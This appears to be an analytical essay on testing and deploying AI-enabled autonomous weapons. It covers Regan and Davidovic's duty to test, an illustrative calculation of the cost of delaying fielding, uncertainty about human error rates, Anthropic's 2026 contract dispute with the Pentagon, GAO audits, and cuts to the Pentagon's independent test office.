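Regan and Davidovic (2023) accept in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* that states may develop such weapons to protect their people. They argue that a state that does so has a moral duty to test the weapons rigorously before deployment and to avoid frightening other states into skipping their own tests.

They suggest that testers may have to give up on precise risk figures, accept some failures and concentrate on making the weapon fail without causing harm. When the risks are high, they prefer data from actual conditions to simulated data. They also favour gradual deployment, quoting a proposal to give machines more freedom step by step, as hospitals do with junior doctors.

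The programme is reasonable and allows for most of the problems with estimates. But "some risk of failure" is no more definite than the directive's "minimise". If developers give up on measuring the risk precisely, they need another way to tell an acceptable weapon from a dangerous one. A robot also can't fail gracefully if it mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle with high confidence.

Gradual fielding means that part of the testing happens during the war. If the robot makes its first 200 attacks without a wrongful one, and investigators have checked them all, the army can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 67 attacks are wrongful. Civilians near the next 200 attacks bear the remaining risk without having agreed to it. The comparison with a junior doctor works best for the early stage, when the robot reports targets and people decide whether to attack, because a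 junior doctor has a senior colleague in the room. An autonomous weapon selects its targets without anyone supervising each decision.

Regan and Davidovic's second duty affects the first. An army that believes its rival is about to field a decisive weapon has a reason to cut its own trials short, and so does its rival. A weapon's software can't be seen from outside, so neither army can check how well the other has tested. Regan and Davidovic recommend sharing general information about test procedures and avoiding talk of an arms race. Hegseth, however, called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" in a January 2026 speech.

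### When delay costs lives

Hegseth's argument for speed deserves consideration. In a memo that month, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An army that waits for better evidence keeps using its existing weapons, which also kill civilians by mistake. Its soldiers may die doing work that a robot could have done, and it may lose to an enemy that didn't wait.

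Whether delaying a new weapon to test it would save more lives than it loses depends on how sure the army already is that the weapon is safer. Suppose existing weapons kill 10 civilians a month by mistake. The army is 80% confident that a new robot would reduce this to 5, but there is a 20% chance that it would kill 40. A three-month test would reveal which is true. The table gives civilian deaths over a year, based on these invented figures.

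| Choice | If the robot is good | If the robot is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the existing weapons | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Field the robot now and keep it all year | 60 | 480 | 144 |
| Test for three months, then field it only if it is good | 75 | 120 | 84 |
| Field it now and withdraw a bad robot after one month | 60 | 150 | 78 |

If the robot is good, 15 more people die while the army waits for the test. On average, the test still saves 60 lives compared with fielding the robot at once and keeping it. The test would do more harm than good only if the army were already more than 96% confident that the robot was good.

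The last row is the best case for Hegseth's view. If the army would notice a bad robot within a month and withdraw it, fielding it now is slightly better than testing. If noticing takes two months, the two choices are equal, and if it takes longer, testing is better. Moving faster would therefore save lives only with good monitoring and honest investigation of attacks, so an army that cuts these to save time undermines the argument for speed.

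The example also overstates the value of testing, because no three-month trial could establish how well a robot would perform in war. It counts only civilian deaths, and including the soldiers a good robot would save could make early fielding the better choice, particularly for a country under attack.

### Whether human error is any better known

People who favour autonomous weapons often reply to critics that soldiers make mistakes too. Wood argues that the right comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using ordinary ones. Regan and Davidovic likewise want testers to compare a weapon with the available alternatives instead of judging it alone. They are right that an army can't avoid all errors, but the comparison requires a human error rate, and no army has a good estimate of it.

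Armed forces have some data on errors that kill their own troops. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or about 24%. Nobody counted how often American crews saw a friendly vehicle and held fire, so these figures don't give the rate at which crews attacked friendly vehicles. The percentage was also high partly because Iraqi forces killed so few Americans.

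Errors against civilians are even harder to count. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first described it as a successful strike on a terrorist and admitted the mistake only after journalists investigated. Journalists don't investigate most strikes, so error rates based on military records would be too low for both humans and robots.

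Testers could avoid relying on combat records by measuring crews and robots on the same range. Some flaws in the test would affect both and partly cancel out in the comparison. For instance, if the surrogate tanks are too easy to recognise, both crews and robots score too well. Flaws don't cancel out in situations that people and machines handle differently, such as a scene that makes no sense, and those situations are the most likely to matter. People also behave differently on a range than in combat, because nobody is shooting at them.

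Comparing two rare failure rates takes even more trials than measuring one. If crews wrongly attack 1 non-target in 1,000 and the robot 1 in 2,000, testers need about 47,000 encounters with non-targets for the crews and as many for the robot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An army that says its robot makes half as many wrongful attacks as a soldier would has almost certainly not tested that claim.

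Not knowing soldiers' error rate doesn't by itself favour fielding an autonomous weapon or withholding it. It does weaken the argument that such a weapon is acceptable because it is better than a human, since that argument depends on knowing both error rates.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

These arguments came up in a contract negotiation in early 2026. Hegseth had instructed the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang reports that the Pentagon then took unprecedented coercive action against the company.

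Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said frontier models weren't yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He didn't oppose such weapons in principle and said they might become important for national defence. The Pentagon replied that it didn't want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, and that a company shouldn't dictate how the armed forces make operational decisions. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official similarly said that a human is always in the loop and that responsibility rests with the chain of command.

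Amodei made a claim about reliability, while the Pentagon's main point was about who gets to decide. A supplier can be right that its product is unfit for a task even if the customer has the legal right to use it.

The Pentagon's assurance about human involvement also permits more autonomy than it seems to. Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler, a Congressional Research Service analyst, who explains that the directive doesn't require manual control of a weapon. A person need only assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously, a description the search robot would fit.

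Amodei's claim is plausible, but neither side gave a failure rate or said what rate would be good enough. Anthropic knows more than anyone about how its models fail in ordinary use, but much less about how they would perform in a weapon on a battlefield. The claim also concerned large general-purpose models, so it has little bearing on a missile with a small recognition program. Frontier models have improved a great deal since early 2026, but only trials of the complete weapon could show whether they have improved enough for this task.

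### Who does the testing

Officials without a fixed threshold depend heavily on the people who produce the estimate. In the United States, two recent audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for Congress and a series of cuts give some idea of the estimators' position.

The first, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), covers weapons in general. GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with practices at leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use detailed digital copies of a product and ask users for feedback throughout. The Pentagon's policies for urgent purchases and software reflected some of these practices, but its policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely didn't. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

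The audit partly supports the Pentagon's complaint about slowness. Major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, up from 10 years in 2019. In a war where countermeasures change within months, a test plan that old would be out of date. But GAO found that programmes often blame testing for delays that began with unrealistic plans. It called testing the "canary in the coal mine" because trials tend to reveal existing problems.

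GAO's remedy also has the drawback of any simulation, since an inaccurate digital copy would mislead testers earlier too.

In the second audit, from October 2026, GAO looked directly at AI. It surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different military AI project, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The projects included weapons and tools that identify targets, process surveillance or support tactical decisions. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's 2021 guidelines for "responsible AI". Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment.

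The six teams that found risks are the least worrying result, since development teams should find risks. It would be more troubling if the other four teams hadn't looked. The four with unaligned requirements matter more for reliability, because testers verify a system against its requirements and may never check what the requirements omit. The three who didn't know about monitoring are a problem for anyone who hopes to catch rare failures after fielding.

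The ten projects GAO picked are too few to represent the more than 300 that the Pentagon has under way. Even if GAO had picked them at random, a result of three in ten would be consistent with anything from about 7% to 65% of all projects. Some of the ten were also at an early stage, and most of the people involved had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, which are nonbinding guidance.

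GAO also found that the office responsible for teaching the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts and was unlikely to fill more. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the shortage and clarify who oversees what, but hadn't acted on them by 22 October.

### Cuts to the independent test office

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, approves the operational test plans of major programmes and judges whether the tests were adequate. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to drop any work that the law doesn't require and to reduce its civilian staff. In November, he directed the Pentagon to reduce oversight of testing and simplify its requirements, so that urgently needed weapons would reach soldiers sooner. GAO had finished its draft by then and didn't assess the change.

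The 2027 budget request would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds. The Senate committee's draft would also make the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries, which is some of the most difficult testing in the Pentagon.

In August 2026, the office removed all its public reports from its website. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, describes a protest letter from two Democrats in Congress, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross. They argued that the annual reports help ensure that the Pentagon fixes critical faults before they injure or kill soldiers. The Pentagon says the cuts to the office will save money, while critics warn of expensive mistakes.

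Independent testers protect the estimate from errors that are hard to see in a final figure, though some of the old oversight may well have been redundant. A programme under pressure has reasons to start from an optimistic prior, choose easy conditions, or report the one version that passed and leave out the nine that failed. An outside office can demand the full record. Removing its reports from a website doesn't change how a weapon performed, and published test results could reveal weaknesses to an enemy. But without public reports, people outside the Pentagon and Congress can no longer check whether the office demanded the full record.

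### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

In September 2026, Hegseth announced a new command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants it to begin operating by October 2027. It is meant to bring the services and industry together to build large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly. Hegseth expects cheap machines to defeat much more expensive weapons, and Pentagon leaders think that scattering efforts among the services has held adoption back.

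Congress must authorise a new combatant command, although according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if legislation is slow. The deadlines Vincent reports cover career paths for robotics specialists, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed to permit a similar command for robotic and autonomous systems. According to a summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk, one Senate bill would also make that command's leader the main operational test authority for such systems. This could shorten the time between a failure in the field and a new trial, which is valuable when an enemy adapts every few months. But the officer responsible for fielding autonomous weapons quickly would also be in charge of the tests that might delay them.
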